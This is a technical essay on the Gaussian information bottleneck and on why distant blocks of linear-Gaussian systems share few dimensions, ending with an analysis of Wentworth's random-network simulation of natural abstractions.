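A linear summary of one Gaussian block can keep all of its information about another, so a linear T loses nothing when memory is unlimited. No nonlinear message does better when memory is limited, though this is less obvious. For this result, Chechik and colleagues rely on an earlier proof by Globerson and Tishby, which uses the entropy power inequality. *The Compound Information Bottleneck Outlook* (2022) gives another proof from the same inequality, which whitens both blocks, splits the problem into separate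 pairs of canonical variates and bounds each pair.

For one pair with correlation ρ, write $Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$, where W is Gaussian noise independent of both X and T. The entropy power inequality gives a lower limit on the entropy of a sum of two independent variables in terms of their separate entropies. Applied here, with h for entropy in bits, it gives

$$2^{2h(Y|T)} \;\ge\; \rho^2\, 2^{2h(X|T)} + (1-\rho^2)\, 2^{2h(W)}$$

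A message that keeps R bits about X lowers the entropy of X by exactly R, whatever form the message takes. The right-hand side therefore depends only on R, and rearranging gives a ceiling on prediction:

$$I(T;Y) \;\le\; -\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1-\rho^2+\rho^2\,2^{-2R}\big)$$

A noisy linear copy of X reaches this ceiling, so no other message of R bits predicts more.

### Why directions enter one at a time

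The slope of the ceiling is the rate at which prediction increases with memory. It is $\rho^2$ at R = 0 and falls steadily as R increases. The first small amount of memory used for direction i therefore adds $\rho_i^2$ bits of prediction per bit of memory. Since a bit of prediction is worth β bits of memory, storing direction i helps only if $\beta\rho_i^2$ exceeds 1, which is the threshold in the formula for $\alpha_i$.

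Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, explain why the best strategy uses only one direction at first. They first standardise both blocks, so that a reading of X with a given amount of noise takes the same number of bits in every direction, and directions differ only in how well the reading predicts Y. All the memory should therefore go to the most predictive direction until the information about Y gained per extra bit falls to the level that the second direction offers at its start. After that, the best strategy divides extra memory between the two directions so that their marginal gains stay equal, at 1/β.

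*On Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Processes* (2022) expresses this as a water-filling rule, in which a single level $\theta$ controls how many bits each direction gets. Let $\mathrm{snr}_i = \rho_i^2/(1-\rho_i^2)$ be the signal-to-noise ratio of direction $i$. Direction $i$ gets $\tfrac12\log_2(\mathrm{snr}_i/\theta)$ bits if $\mathrm{snr}_i > \theta$, and none otherwise. The exchange rate is $\beta = 1 + 1/\theta$.

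### A worked example

The earlier blocks have canonical correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, so the thresholds are about 1.23, 4 and 100.

| β | Directions in T | Bits kept, I(X;T) | Bits predicted, I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.42 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2 | 6.88 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 11.89 | 1.41 |

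Chechik and colleagues call the plot of bits predicted against bits kept the information curve. It starts with a slope of 0.81, the square of the largest canonical correlation, and flattens towards the 1.41 bits that the two blocks share. No message can lie above the curve. The number of directions jumps at each threshold, but the curve has no kink there because the weight on a new direction starts from zero.

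The second direction enters when T already keeps 1.84 bits, and the third when it keeps 6.88. (Chechik and colleagues' printed formula for these points omits a factor of one half that follows from their own expression for I(X;T). Without it, the second direction would enter at 3.68 bits.) A message restricted to the first direction follows the same curve up to 1.84 bits and then levels off at 1.20 bits of prediction.

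The third direction adds very little prediction for the memory it uses. At β = 1,000, it takes up 1.67 bits of memory to predict 0.007 bits. Raising β from 100 to 1,000 adds 5 bits to the message but only 0.02 bits of prediction.

### What the bottleneck adds to canonical correlation analysis

Direction i is worth including only if β, the maximum number of bits of memory we are willing to use per bit of prediction, exceeds $1/\rho_i^2$. A cut-off on canonical correlations therefore corresponds to a value of β. The cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6 considered earlier correspond to β of about 11 and 2.8. Like the canonical correlations, these thresholds do not depend on the units of measurement.

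The solution also fixes the relative scale of the directions, which canonical correlation analysis leaves free. According to Chechik and colleagues, users of canonical correlation analysis typically choose the number of variates with a significance test and weight each one by its canonical correlation. In the example, this makes the first weight 1.8 times the second. The bottleneck weights at β = 100 are 20.5 and 5.7, so the first is 3.6 times the second. The difference matters to an engineer who has to divide a limited channel between two signals.

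But the method does not determine β. A sensor's energy budget can set it, but a researcher asking whether two distant blocks share only a few dimensions has no obvious basis for choosing a value. In that case, the thresholds can at most show whether the rank is robust to the choice of β. In the example, the effective rank is two for every β between 4 and 100, so someone who reports a rank of two does not need to defend a precise value of β. If the canonical correlations instead declined gradually, almost any change in β would change the rank.

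The bottleneck uses the same directions as canonical correlation analysis. Tavakoli and Bose show this by factoring the optimal weights as $A(\beta) = D(\beta)\,W$, where W computes the canonical variates and D is a diagonal matrix that contains all the dependence on β. They also proved a more general result for any distribution: a fixed first stage that preserves all the information X has about Y does not worsen the optimum at any β. To test the idea on four sets of images, they trained a neural network once with no penalty on memory, froze it, and fitted a small compressor and decoder for each of eight memory budgets. Across the budgets, this method classified an average of 65.6% of images correctly, compared with 57.3% for networks trained from scratch at each budget, and needed about an eighth of the training computation. Most of the advantage came at strong compression, where the networks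 trained from scratch collapsed.

*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) shows that if a subset M of the variables in X separates the rest of X from Y, then M and Y have the same non-zero canonical correlations as X and Y. Restricting the message to M therefore loses no information about Y, for any number of dimensions. For a patch of metal, a researcher could compute the whole information curve from the rim alone.

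The thresholds do not depend on using mutual information to measure cost and value. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023), in *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, replaced it with measures based on the Rényi and Jeffreys divergences, obtained an exact Gaussian solution and found similar transitions. The Gaussian assumption matters much more. *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit* (2017) transforms non-Gaussian data to be as close to Gaussian as possible, then applies the Gaussian solution, but this gives only a lower bound on the true information curve.

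### The distant environment as Y

So far Y has been any block someone wants to predict. To find what a region shares with distant parts of a system, one can let Y be everything beyond a certain distance from the region. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel made this choice in their 2018 work on the renormalization group, a family of methods in physics for describing a system at larger and larger scales. Each step averages over the finest remaining detail and adjusts the description to compensate. Physicists call a quantity relevant if its influence grows from step to step.

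Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, showed that this notion of relevance agrees with the bottleneck's. They considered a long cylinder of particles with short-range interactions, at a critical point, where fluctuations occur at all length scales. They divided the cylinder into a region X, a buffer of $L_B$ slices, and an environment Y beyond it.

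A transfer matrix relates each slice of the cylinder to the next, so crossing the buffer means multiplying by this matrix $L_B$ times. If $\lambda_0$ is its largest eigenvalue and $\lambda_1$ the next, all dependence between X and Y shrinks at least as fast as the power $(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)^{L_B}$. With a long enough buffer, only the slowest-fading term matters:

$$P(x\mid y) \approx P(x)\,\big[1 + \varepsilon\, r(x)\, s(y)\big], \qquad \varepsilon = (\lambda_1/\lambda_0)^{L_B}$$

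Here r(x) is a single number that depends on the region's edge next to the buffer, and s(y) is its counterpart on the edge of the environment. Both have mean zero and variance one, so the correlation between them is ε. Gordon and colleagues found that the optimal message depends on the region only through r(x), and that r(x) corresponds to the most relevant quantity in the sense of the renormalization group. The message carries no information until β reaches $1/\varepsilon^2$. This is the Gaussian threshold with ε as the canonical correlation, although the system need not be Gaussian.

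The threshold for predicting a distant region therefore rises exponentially with the length of the buffer. One example is the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At its critical point, the most relevant quantity is the magnetization. On a wide cylinder, the threshold is about 4.8 if the buffer is as long as the circumference, and about 111 if it is three times as long.

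Gordon and colleagues checked the theory by solving the bottleneck equations numerically for this model, with a single spin as the message. Below the predicted threshold the message was random, and above it the message followed the magnetization at the region's edge, in close agreement with the formula. The cylinder was only three sites around, and the analytical solution applies only near the first threshold in systems with one most relevant quantity. Within those limits, the result is good evidence for abstractability in a nonlinear system, because one number accounts for nearly all of the little information the region shares with its distant environment.

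Solving the equations directly is impractical for large systems. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) uses a neural network to estimate the information that a region's summary shares with the region's environment, while adjusting the summary to increase that information. The network learns to distinguish real pairs of summary and environment from pairs whose two parts were drawn separately. The method fixes the number of values the summary can take instead of setting β. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023) extends the method from regular grids to arbitrary graphs.

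### Repeated compression and the choice of Y

Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, started from the Gaussian solution and looked for the structure of a renormalization scheme inside it. They found that compressing X at $\beta_1$ and then compressing the result at $\beta_2$ is equivalent to a single optimal compression at

$$\beta = \frac{\beta_1\beta_2}{\beta_1+\beta_2-1}$$

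Two successive compressions at β = 6, for example, are equivalent to one at β = 3.3. In the worked example, a single compression at β = 6 keeps the direction with correlation 0.5, but the pair removes it. The values of $b = \beta/(\beta-1)$ for successive compressions multiply, as do the factors by which successive renormalization steps shrink lengths, although the definition of b does not involve length.

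Their second result concerns how a scheme removes detail. Some schemes delete every wave component shorter than a chosen wavelength, while others use a function called a regulator to suppress components gradually. The bottleneck corresponds to gradual suppression because T is noisy. Kline and Palmer worked out its regulator for a fluctuating field X influenced by a random source Y that is independent from point to point. It equals the Litim regulator, a standard choice in physics, multiplied by the fraction of each component's variance that remains once the source is known, so it approaches the Litim regulator as the source weakens.

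Long waves can drop out of the summary before short ones if the strength of the source Y depends on wavelength in a suitable way. With another source, the components that the bottleneck ranks are not waves at all. So the bottleneck favours large-scale features only if Y makes them useful for prediction. Gordon and colleagues therefore need the buffer. Without it, the environment would include the region's immediate neighbours, which short-range details would help to predict.

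Y can also be distant from X in time. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) takes X to be the current state of a system and Y its future. The most predictive summary then consists of the functions of the state whose influence decays most slowly. In numerical tests, these functions entered the summary one at a time as β increased. In a flowing fluid, the slowest-decaying functions usually describe large coherent patterns.

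Kline and Palmer's exact results apply only to finite systems with Gaussian statistics, so they do not cover the most interesting behaviour at critical points. Kline and Palmer suggest using the Gaussian regulator for other systems too, although it is no longer optimal there.

Some AI safety researchers hope to use these ideas to interpret neural networks. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme to find which fine-grained details of a network one can safely ignore at a chosen level of description. They review several methods, including the bottleneck with a buffer. A buffer requires a notion of distance, which can be defined in several ways for a network. Two internal states might count as close because they respond to neighbouring words, or because the network treats them as similar. Greenspan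 and colleagues warn that if the notion of distance does not match how the network's parts interact, the method could produce descriptions that nobody can interpret.

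## Why distant parts of a linear system share few dimensions

In a linear-Gaussian system, a narrow separator between X and Y limits the exact rank of $\Sigma_{xy}$, which counts every non-zero singular value. Noise limits the effective rank, because most dimensions of a signal fade faster than the strongest one as it passes through many layers. Moving X and Y farther apart mainly reduces the effective rank, and often leaves the exact rank unchanged.

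### Separators and exact rank

Suppose Z separates two Gaussian blocks X and Y, all with mean zero. The best linear prediction of X from Z is $\Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}Z$, and the prediction of Y has the same form. Given Z, the two prediction errors are independent, so all the covariance between X and Y comes from the predictions:

$$\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{zz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\Sigma_{zy} = \Sigma_{xz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{zy}$$

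A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. If Z has r variables, the middle factor is r × r, so the rank of $\Sigma_{xy}$ is at most r. This holds for every separator, so the rank cannot exceed the number of variables in the smallest one.

For a small chain, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ feed a single variable z, which feeds $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$z = x_1 + x_2 + e, \qquad y_1 = z + n_1, \qquad y_2 = 2z + n_2$$

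If $x_1$, $x_2$ and the three noise terms are independent with variance 1, then z has variance 3. Its covariance is 1 with each x, 3 with $y_1$ and 6 with $y_2$. The formula gives

$$\Sigma_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac13\cdot\begin{pmatrix}3 & 6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two rows are equal, so the rank is one. The summary of X is $x_1 + x_2$, and the only non-zero canonical correlation is 0.79. Adding a hundred more variables to Y, each a multiple of z plus noise, would leave the rank at one.

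In an undirected network, any two variables without a link are independent given all the others. *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) shows that for almost every choice of link strengths in such a network, the rank equals the size of the smallest separator, so the bound is usually exact. By Menger's theorem, this size is also the largest number of paths from X to Y that share no variables.

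Suppose X and Y are two 10 × 10 squares in a very large square grid, far from its edge, and each variable is linked to its four neighbours. The smallest separator is the rim of either square, which has 36 variables. The exact rank is therefore 36 for almost every choice of link strengths, whether the squares are 20 or 20,000 steps apart. The separator bound explains why the rank is below 100 but not why the effective rank is only three or four.

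In a Bayes net, the directions of the arrows matter too. Sullivant and colleagues write each covariance as a sum over treks. A trek runs from one variable back along the arrows to a common source, then forward to the other variable. Either leg may have length zero. The rank of $\Sigma_{xy}$ is at most the smallest number of variables needed to block every trek between $x$ and $y$, and it equals this number for almost every choice of weights.

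This number can be smaller than the size of the smallest separator. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both influence $y_1$, let $y_1$ influence $y_2$, and let a hidden variable h influence both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Every trek from X to Y passes through $y_1$, so the rank is one. But $y_1$ does not separate X from $y_2$. If $y_1$ is high although both x's are low, then h is probably high, and so is $y_2$. The smallest separators here have two variables.

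A single variable on every path can also carry two dimensions. Let u and w be independent causes of c, with $c = u + w + e$. Let X contain noisy copies of u and c, and let Y contain noisy copies of w and c. If u, w and e have variance 1, then

$$\Sigma_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank two. Here c blocks some treks on the leg towards X and others on the leg towards Y, so it counts twice. Sullivant and colleagues call a network of this kind a spider. Counting the variables at a visible bottleneck is therefore safe only if those variables really do make the two sides independent.

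### How noise lowers the effective rank

Whitening turns the separator formula into a simple product. Write $K_{xy}$ for the cross-covariance of X and Y after whitening, as before. Then

$$K_{xy} = \big(\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{-1/2}\big)\big(\Sigma_{zz}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{zy}\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}\big) = K_{xz}K_{zy}$$

If the system is a chain of layers, each of which separates the layers on either side of it, repeating this step gives $K_{xy} = K_1K_2\cdots K_n$, with one factor for each pair of neighbouring layers. The singular values of each factor are the canonical correlations between that pair, so none exceeds 1. The largest correlation between X and Y is at most the product of the largest correlations for each pair.

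The simplest case has two channels that do not mix. Suppose neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.9 in the first channel and 0.6 in the second.

| Steps | First correlation | Second correlation | Second ÷ first | Bits in first | Bits in second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.078 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.09 | 0.00003 |
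| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.000000001 |

The exact rank is two at every distance. With a cut-off of 0.1 on the correlations, the effective rank is two up to four steps, one from five to 21, and zero from 22 on. With a cut-off at a tenth of the largest correlation, the effective rank falls to one at six steps and stays there. A relative cut-off can therefore give a one-dimensional summary even when the blocks share almost no information.

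In general, layers mix their signals, and the direction one layer transmits best may not be the one the next transmits best. Oseledets's multiplicative ergodic theorem covers this case. *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015) explains that if independent random matrices come from the same suitable distribution, the i-th singular value of a product of n of them behaves like $e^{\lambda_i n}$ for large n. The constants $\lambda_i$ are called Lyapunov exponents. If the first exponent is larger than the second, the ratio of the first singular value to the second grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

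The same review gives exponents for random matrices that exactly describe the following noisy chain. The chain starts with ten independent signals of variance one. Each layer adds one fresh noise signal, rotates all eleven at random, and discards one. Each factor in the product is then a 10 × 10 corner of a random 11 × 11 rotation matrix. In the long run, the strongest direction keeps 0.949 of its correlation per layer, the second strongest 0.943, and the weakest 0.5.

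If every direction faded at exactly its long-run rate, a cut-off of 0.1 would give an effective rank of eight after ten layers, six after 20, one after 40 and zero after 50, while the exact rank would stay at ten. After 40 layers the first correlation would be only about 1.3 times the second, so the effective rank of one would depend heavily on the cut-off.

Wide layers make this problem worse. For N × N matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the review's formula implies a gap of about 1/(2N) between the top two exponents. With N = 100, the first singular value takes about 460 layers to become ten times the second. Random mixing and noise alone therefore do not produce a few strong shared dimensions at a moderate distance. A few directions must also fade much more slowly than the rest, as the rotation of a rigid gear does.

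### Why the choice of Y barely matters

The product also explains why different distant blocks tend to pick out the same directions in X. Suppose the first several layers beyond X lie between it and every distant block. Let P be the product for these shared layers and R the product for the rest of the way to a particular Y, so that $K_{xy} = PR$. If the first singular value $s_1$ of P is much larger than the others, then $P \approx s_1\, p_1 q_1^\top$ and

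$$K_{xy} \approx s_1\, p_1\,\big(q_1^\top R\big)$$

Only the part in brackets depends on Y. Every distant block therefore has nearly the same leading direction in X, $p_1$, unless R almost completely suppresses $q_1$.

In the two-channel chain, suppose Y is a single variable that responds equally to both channels after ten steps. Its preferred direction in X differs from the first channel by 1 degree. If Y instead responds ten times more strongly to the second channel, the difference is 10 degrees after ten steps and 0.2 degrees after 20. The exception is a Y that responds only to the second channel, because its preferred direction is that channel at any distance.

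Theorems about long products confirm this. *Explicit bounds for separation between Oseledets subspaces* (2018) shows that, under suitable conditions, adding one more factor to a product of n moves these subspaces by an amount that shrinks exponentially with n. *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021) shows that the rate of convergence is at least the gap between the exponents. If several exponents are equal or nearly equal, only the subspace spanned by their directions is stable, and different choices of Y may pick out different directions within it.

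### From a chain to a plane

In a planar network, the natural separators around X are rings, which get longer with distance. A ring at radius r contains roughly 2πr variables, but only about r layers lie inside it. The width therefore always exceeds the length, so the theorem about long products does not apply. The factors also change shape from ring to ring, and a distant Y occupies only a small part of the outermost ring.

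Geometry can still separate the correlations. One example is a large sheet of small masses, each connected to its neighbours by springs. The masses move only up and down, and heat keeps them jittering. For displacements $x$, the elastic energy is $\tfrac12 x^\top M x$, where the matrix $M$ depends on the springs. At thermal equilibrium, the displacements are Gaussian, with a covariance matrix proportional to $M^{-1}$.

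Suppose the sheet is uniform and fine enough to treat as continuous. Let X be a disc of radius a, and let Y be everything beyond a larger radius R. Any displacement around a circle is a sum of patterns with m = 0, 1, 2 and so on waves around the circumference. Patterns with different m are independent, and each one forms its own chain in the logarithm of the radius. For m of 1 or more, a pattern's correlation falls by a factor of $e^m$ per unit of log radius, so the canonical correlations are

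$$\rho = (a/R)^m$$

with two for each m, because a wave has both a sine and a cosine part. The m = 0 pattern is the average height around the circle, and it fades much more slowly. If a is 1, R is 10 and a clamp holds the sheet flat at radius 1,000, the canonical correlations are 0.82, then 0.1 twice, 0.01 twice, and so on. With a cut-off of 0.05, the effective rank is three. The exact rank is infinite in the continuous sheet, and in a fine grid it is about the size of the disc's rim.

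This also shows how a plane differs from a chain when Y is a smaller block. Every distant block depends mainly on the disc's average height. The next two patterns are tilts, one east–west and one north–south. A block far to the east depends more on the east–west tilt, and a block far to the north depends more on the north–south tilt. The first direction in X is therefore the same for both blocks, but the second can differ.

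### Hierarchical matrices

Numerical analysts found similar structure while looking for ways to store very large matrices. A hierarchical matrix divides its variables into regions of space and stores the block for each pair of well-separated regions as a low-rank product. For $n$ variables and blocks of rank $k$, this takes on the order of $nk\log n$ numbers instead of $n^2$.

Armstrong, Damle and Otto (2026), in *Estimating Hierarchically Rank Structured Covariance Matrices*, call two regions well separated if the distance between them is at least $1/\eta$ times the larger region's diameter, where η is a chosen constant. They assume that the covariance becomes smoother with distance. More precisely, at two points a distance r apart, its derivatives of order m are at most $c\, m!\,(\gamma/r)^m$ times the largest variance. In d dimensions, a polynomial of degree below k in the position within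 one region then approximates the covariance with any point in the other, with an error of at most

$$\frac{c\,q^k}{1-q}, \qquad q = \gamma\eta\sqrt d < 1$$

times the largest variance. In a plane with γ = 1 and a distance of ten diameters, the ten polynomials of degree below four bring the error under 0.0005c. The bound does not depend on how many variables each region contains, so a finer grid adds variables without adding terms.

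Smoothness is a strong assumption for a real material, where steel may lie next to rubber. Bebendorf and Hackbusch (2002), in *Existence of H-Matrix Approximants to the Inverse FE-Matrix of Elliptic Operators*, removed it for a large class of equations, including those for steady heat flow and a stretched sheet at rest. An elliptic operator relates the height of such a sheet to the forces on it, and its inverse, the Green's function, gives the response at one point to a push at another. They let the stiffness jump from place to place, provided it stayed between positive limits, and showed that sums of products $f_i(x)\,g_i(y)$ still approximate the Green's function between well-separated regions. Each product adds only one to the rank. The covariance of the heated sheet is proportional to the inverse of such an operator, so the result covers sheets with very uneven springs.

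Their proof showed that the error falls exponentially as the block rank rises, but only until it reaches the error from replacing the continuous equation with a finite matrix. *H-matrix approximability of the inverses of FEM matrices* (2013) removed this limit. Neither result covers every local linear system. For example, a random Bayes net with both positive and negative weights, such as the one Wentworth simulated, need not correspond to any elliptic operator.

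These approximations apply to $\Sigma_{xy}$ before whitening and can fail after it. For example, a Gaussian field on a line with covariance $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ is so smooth that a noiseless record of any interval determines the whole field. Two distant intervals therefore have infinitely many canonical correlations equal to 1, even though every covariance between them is tiny and the singular values of $\Sigma_{xy}$ fall extremely fast. A little measurement noise in each interval destroys almost all of this shared information. So for very smooth systems, a count of shared dimensions means little unless it assumes a realistic noise level.

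### Past and future

A system's past and future are also two blocks, and its present state separates them. Loubaton and Tieplova (2019), in *On the behaviour of large empirical autocovariance matrices*, describe the standard linear model, in which a hidden state s of P numbers drives the observations u:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + \text{noise}, \qquad u_t = C s_t + \text{noise}$$

The covariance between observations k steps apart is $CA^{k-1}G$, where G is the covariance of the next state with the current observation. Let X contain the last L observations and Y the next L. Their cross-covariance is a Hankel matrix, in which each entry depends only on the time between the two observations. It is the product of a matrix that predicts future observations from the state and a matrix that relates the state to past observations. Its rank is P whenever L is at least P, where P is the smallest state dimension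 that can produce these covariances.

Suppose the state consists of the two channels from before, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 per step, and each observation is their sum. If each channel has variance 1, the covariances at one, two, three and four steps are 1.5, 1.17, 0.945 and 0.7857. The 2 × 2 Hankel matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 1.17\\ 1.17 & 0.945\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is 0.0486, so it has rank two. From the third covariance on, each equals 1.5 times the previous one minus 0.54 times the one before that. Every further row is therefore a combination of the two rows before it, so the rank stays at two however long the record is.

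Conversely, Ho and Kalman's construction recovers a state from the Hankel matrix. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) gives a proof. The construction enlarges the matrix until adding another row or column of blocks no longer raises its rank r, then factors it into two parts with r dimensions between them. Moving every entry one step later in time is then equivalent to inserting an r × r matrix between the two parts, and this matrix serves as A. *Identification of linear dynamical systems and machine learning* (2020) credits Kalman with the result that the smallest state is unique up to a change of coordinates.

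The rank matches the size of the separator more closely here than in a network of given variables. In the Bayes net with a hidden cause h, the rank was one although every separator had two variables. A state can be any combination of quantities, including unmeasured ones, so its smallest possible dimension always equals the rank.

Leaving a gap of g steps between past and future inserts a factor $A^g$ into the product. If A is invertible, the exact rank stays at P, while the effective rank shrinks as the weaker parts of the state fade. If A is not invertible, the exact rank can fall as well. For example, suppose each observation is the sum of the current and previous values of a random noise. Neighbouring observations share one noise value, so past and future share one dimension. Skipping one observation between them reduces the rank to zero.

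### When distant blocks share many dimensions

The Lyapunov exponents separate only if some directions fade faster than others. If no noise enters the chain of random rotations and no signal leaves it, all ten exponents are zero and all ten signals arrive intact at any distance. Similarly, a telescope on Earth can receive a detailed image of the Moon. Light from each patch of the surface crosses nearly empty space on its own path, so millions of brightness values reach the telescope from 384,000 kilometres away.

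Noise does not lower the relative rank if it affects all channels equally. A hundred separate wires that each keep a correlation of 0.9 per step have a hundred equal canonical correlations at any length. With a cut-off of 0.1, the effective rank is 100 for up to 21 steps and zero after that, so there is no distance at which a short summary is enough. It can be hard to predict whether a system behaves like this. *Universal Gap Growth for Lyapunov Exponents of Perturbed Matrix Products* (2023) notes that determining whether any Lyapunov exponents coincide is still hard in general.

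Low rank can also fail if no two blocks are far apart. Suppose each of 50,000 variables is linked to six others chosen at random. The number of variables at each distance from a block X of 100 variables grows up to fivefold per step, so most of the network lies within about four steps of X. The smallest separator may then be X itself, and the separator bound only limits the rank to 100. There are also few layers between X and Y where noise can weaken some directions more than others.

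## Wentworth's simulation of a random linear network

In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth tested abstractability on a random linear-Gaussian network of 50,000 variables. Distant blocks of more than a hundred variables seemed to share about three dimensions, and two of these were nearly the same for both distant blocks he tried. But he counted raw singular values rather than canonical correlations, so the result is weaker evidence about how much information the blocks share.

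### The experiment

Wentworth placed the network's variables on a plane and linked them by Delaunay triangulation, which joins neighbouring points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. Nearly all links are therefore short, and variables far apart on the plane are also many links apart. He chose this layout to resemble physical space, where most influences pass through whatever lies in between. He gave each link a direction and a random weight drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/3.

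A triangulation of n points has just under 3n links, so each variable has about three parents on average. If the points fill a square evenly, the square is about 224 variables wide, and a round block of 110 variables is about 12 wide. Two randomly placed blocks are then typically about ten block widths apart.

Wentworth picked three blocks at random, the first two with 109 and 129 variables. He took the SVD of the cross-covariance between blocks 1 and 2, and again between blocks 1 and 3. These are the ten largest singular values for each pair:

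| | Blocks 1 and 2 | Ratio to largest | Blocks 1 and 3 | Ratio to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 × 10⁵ | 1 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| 2 | 120 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,200 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.10 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
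| 8 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.018 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 9 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a singular value near 10⁻¹⁶ of the largest can't be distinguished from zero. That leaves at most seven nonzero values for the first pair and eight for the second. Since an SVD often loses half of the digits in practice, Wentworth trusted only values above about 10⁻⁸ of the largest. Each pair has three such values, so he estimated that the true number of nonzero values is about three.

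Both counts are effective ranks, with rounding error as the cut-off. The exact rank is probably a few dozen, because for almost every choice of weights it equals the smallest number of variables needed to cut every trek between the blocks.

Wentworth then compared the directions in block 1 that the two decompositions had found. The two leading singular vectors had a correlation of about 0.996, an angle of about 5 degrees, and so did the two second singular vectors. Two random directions in 109 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.1. The next few directions also matched fairly well, and the rest looked like noise. He concluded that three numbers probably summarise block 1 for either distant block, and that two of the three are the same for both.

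Other runs gave similar results. The summary sometimes had two, four or five dimensions, and the number of matching directions varied. The method failed mainly when two blocks overlapped or lay very close together.

Wentworth also presented the result at Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), a summit on applying category theory, a branch of mathematics, to problems such as AI safety. His slides have the same title as his earlier essay, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. They list singular values of 5.98 × 10⁵, 121, 0.191, 0.00103 and 0.000201. These are the first five values for blocks 1 and 2, so they come from the same run. In the slides he makes the slightly weaker claim that one can pick the blocks so that the summaries have few dimensions.

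### Three checks

The variables on a block's rim separate it from the rest of the network, so the SVD might just have found the rim. To test this, Wentworth fixed the centre of a block and enlarged it step by step. The number of rim variables grew while the number of summary variables stayed flat, so the summary is much smaller than the rim. The cut-off could explain some of the flatness, though, because a larger block can have a larger leading singular value, which raises the threshold for all the others.

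Wentworth also replaced the mesh with an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every pair of variables has the same chance of being linked. Even the most distant variables in such a graph are only a few steps apart, so he did not expect it to abstract well. He found 10 or 12 dimensions, and the leading directions matched in some cases but not in others. He thought this was surprisingly good. The result also shows that his count can be low even when the blocks are not far apart, so the mesh's three dimensions are better compared with the random graph's 10 or 12 than with the 110 variables in a block.

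The third check concerns the size of the weights. Wentworth found that noise wipes out all distant information if the weights are small enough, and that one giant component dominates if they are large enough. Both effects can be seen in a single chain where each variable is w times the previous one plus noise of variance 1, and the first variable also has variance 1. With w = 0.5, the correlation between variables 20 steps apart is about a millionth. With w = 1.5, the signal outgrows the noise added later, and the correlation never falls below 0.74. In a network with many such signals, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates the others.

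Wentworth set the variance of the weights at the boundary between these two regimes. He argued that a system that abstracts well at the boundary should abstract well at any variance, since both extremes abstract well for trivial reasons. This is plausible, but it is an extrapolation, because he gives no counts for other variances.

The singular values suggest that signals grew a great deal in at least part of the network. Averaged over the random weights, a variable's variance is the noise variance plus two-thirds of the sum of its parents' variances, so with three parents the average variance roughly doubles at each step. A few huge values dominate this average, and a typical variable's variance grows more slowly, so the typical behaviour could still be near the boundary. But if the noise has variance 1, a singular value of 7.5 × 10¹¹ requires at least one of the two blocks to have a direction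 with a variance that large.

### Whether raw singular values count information

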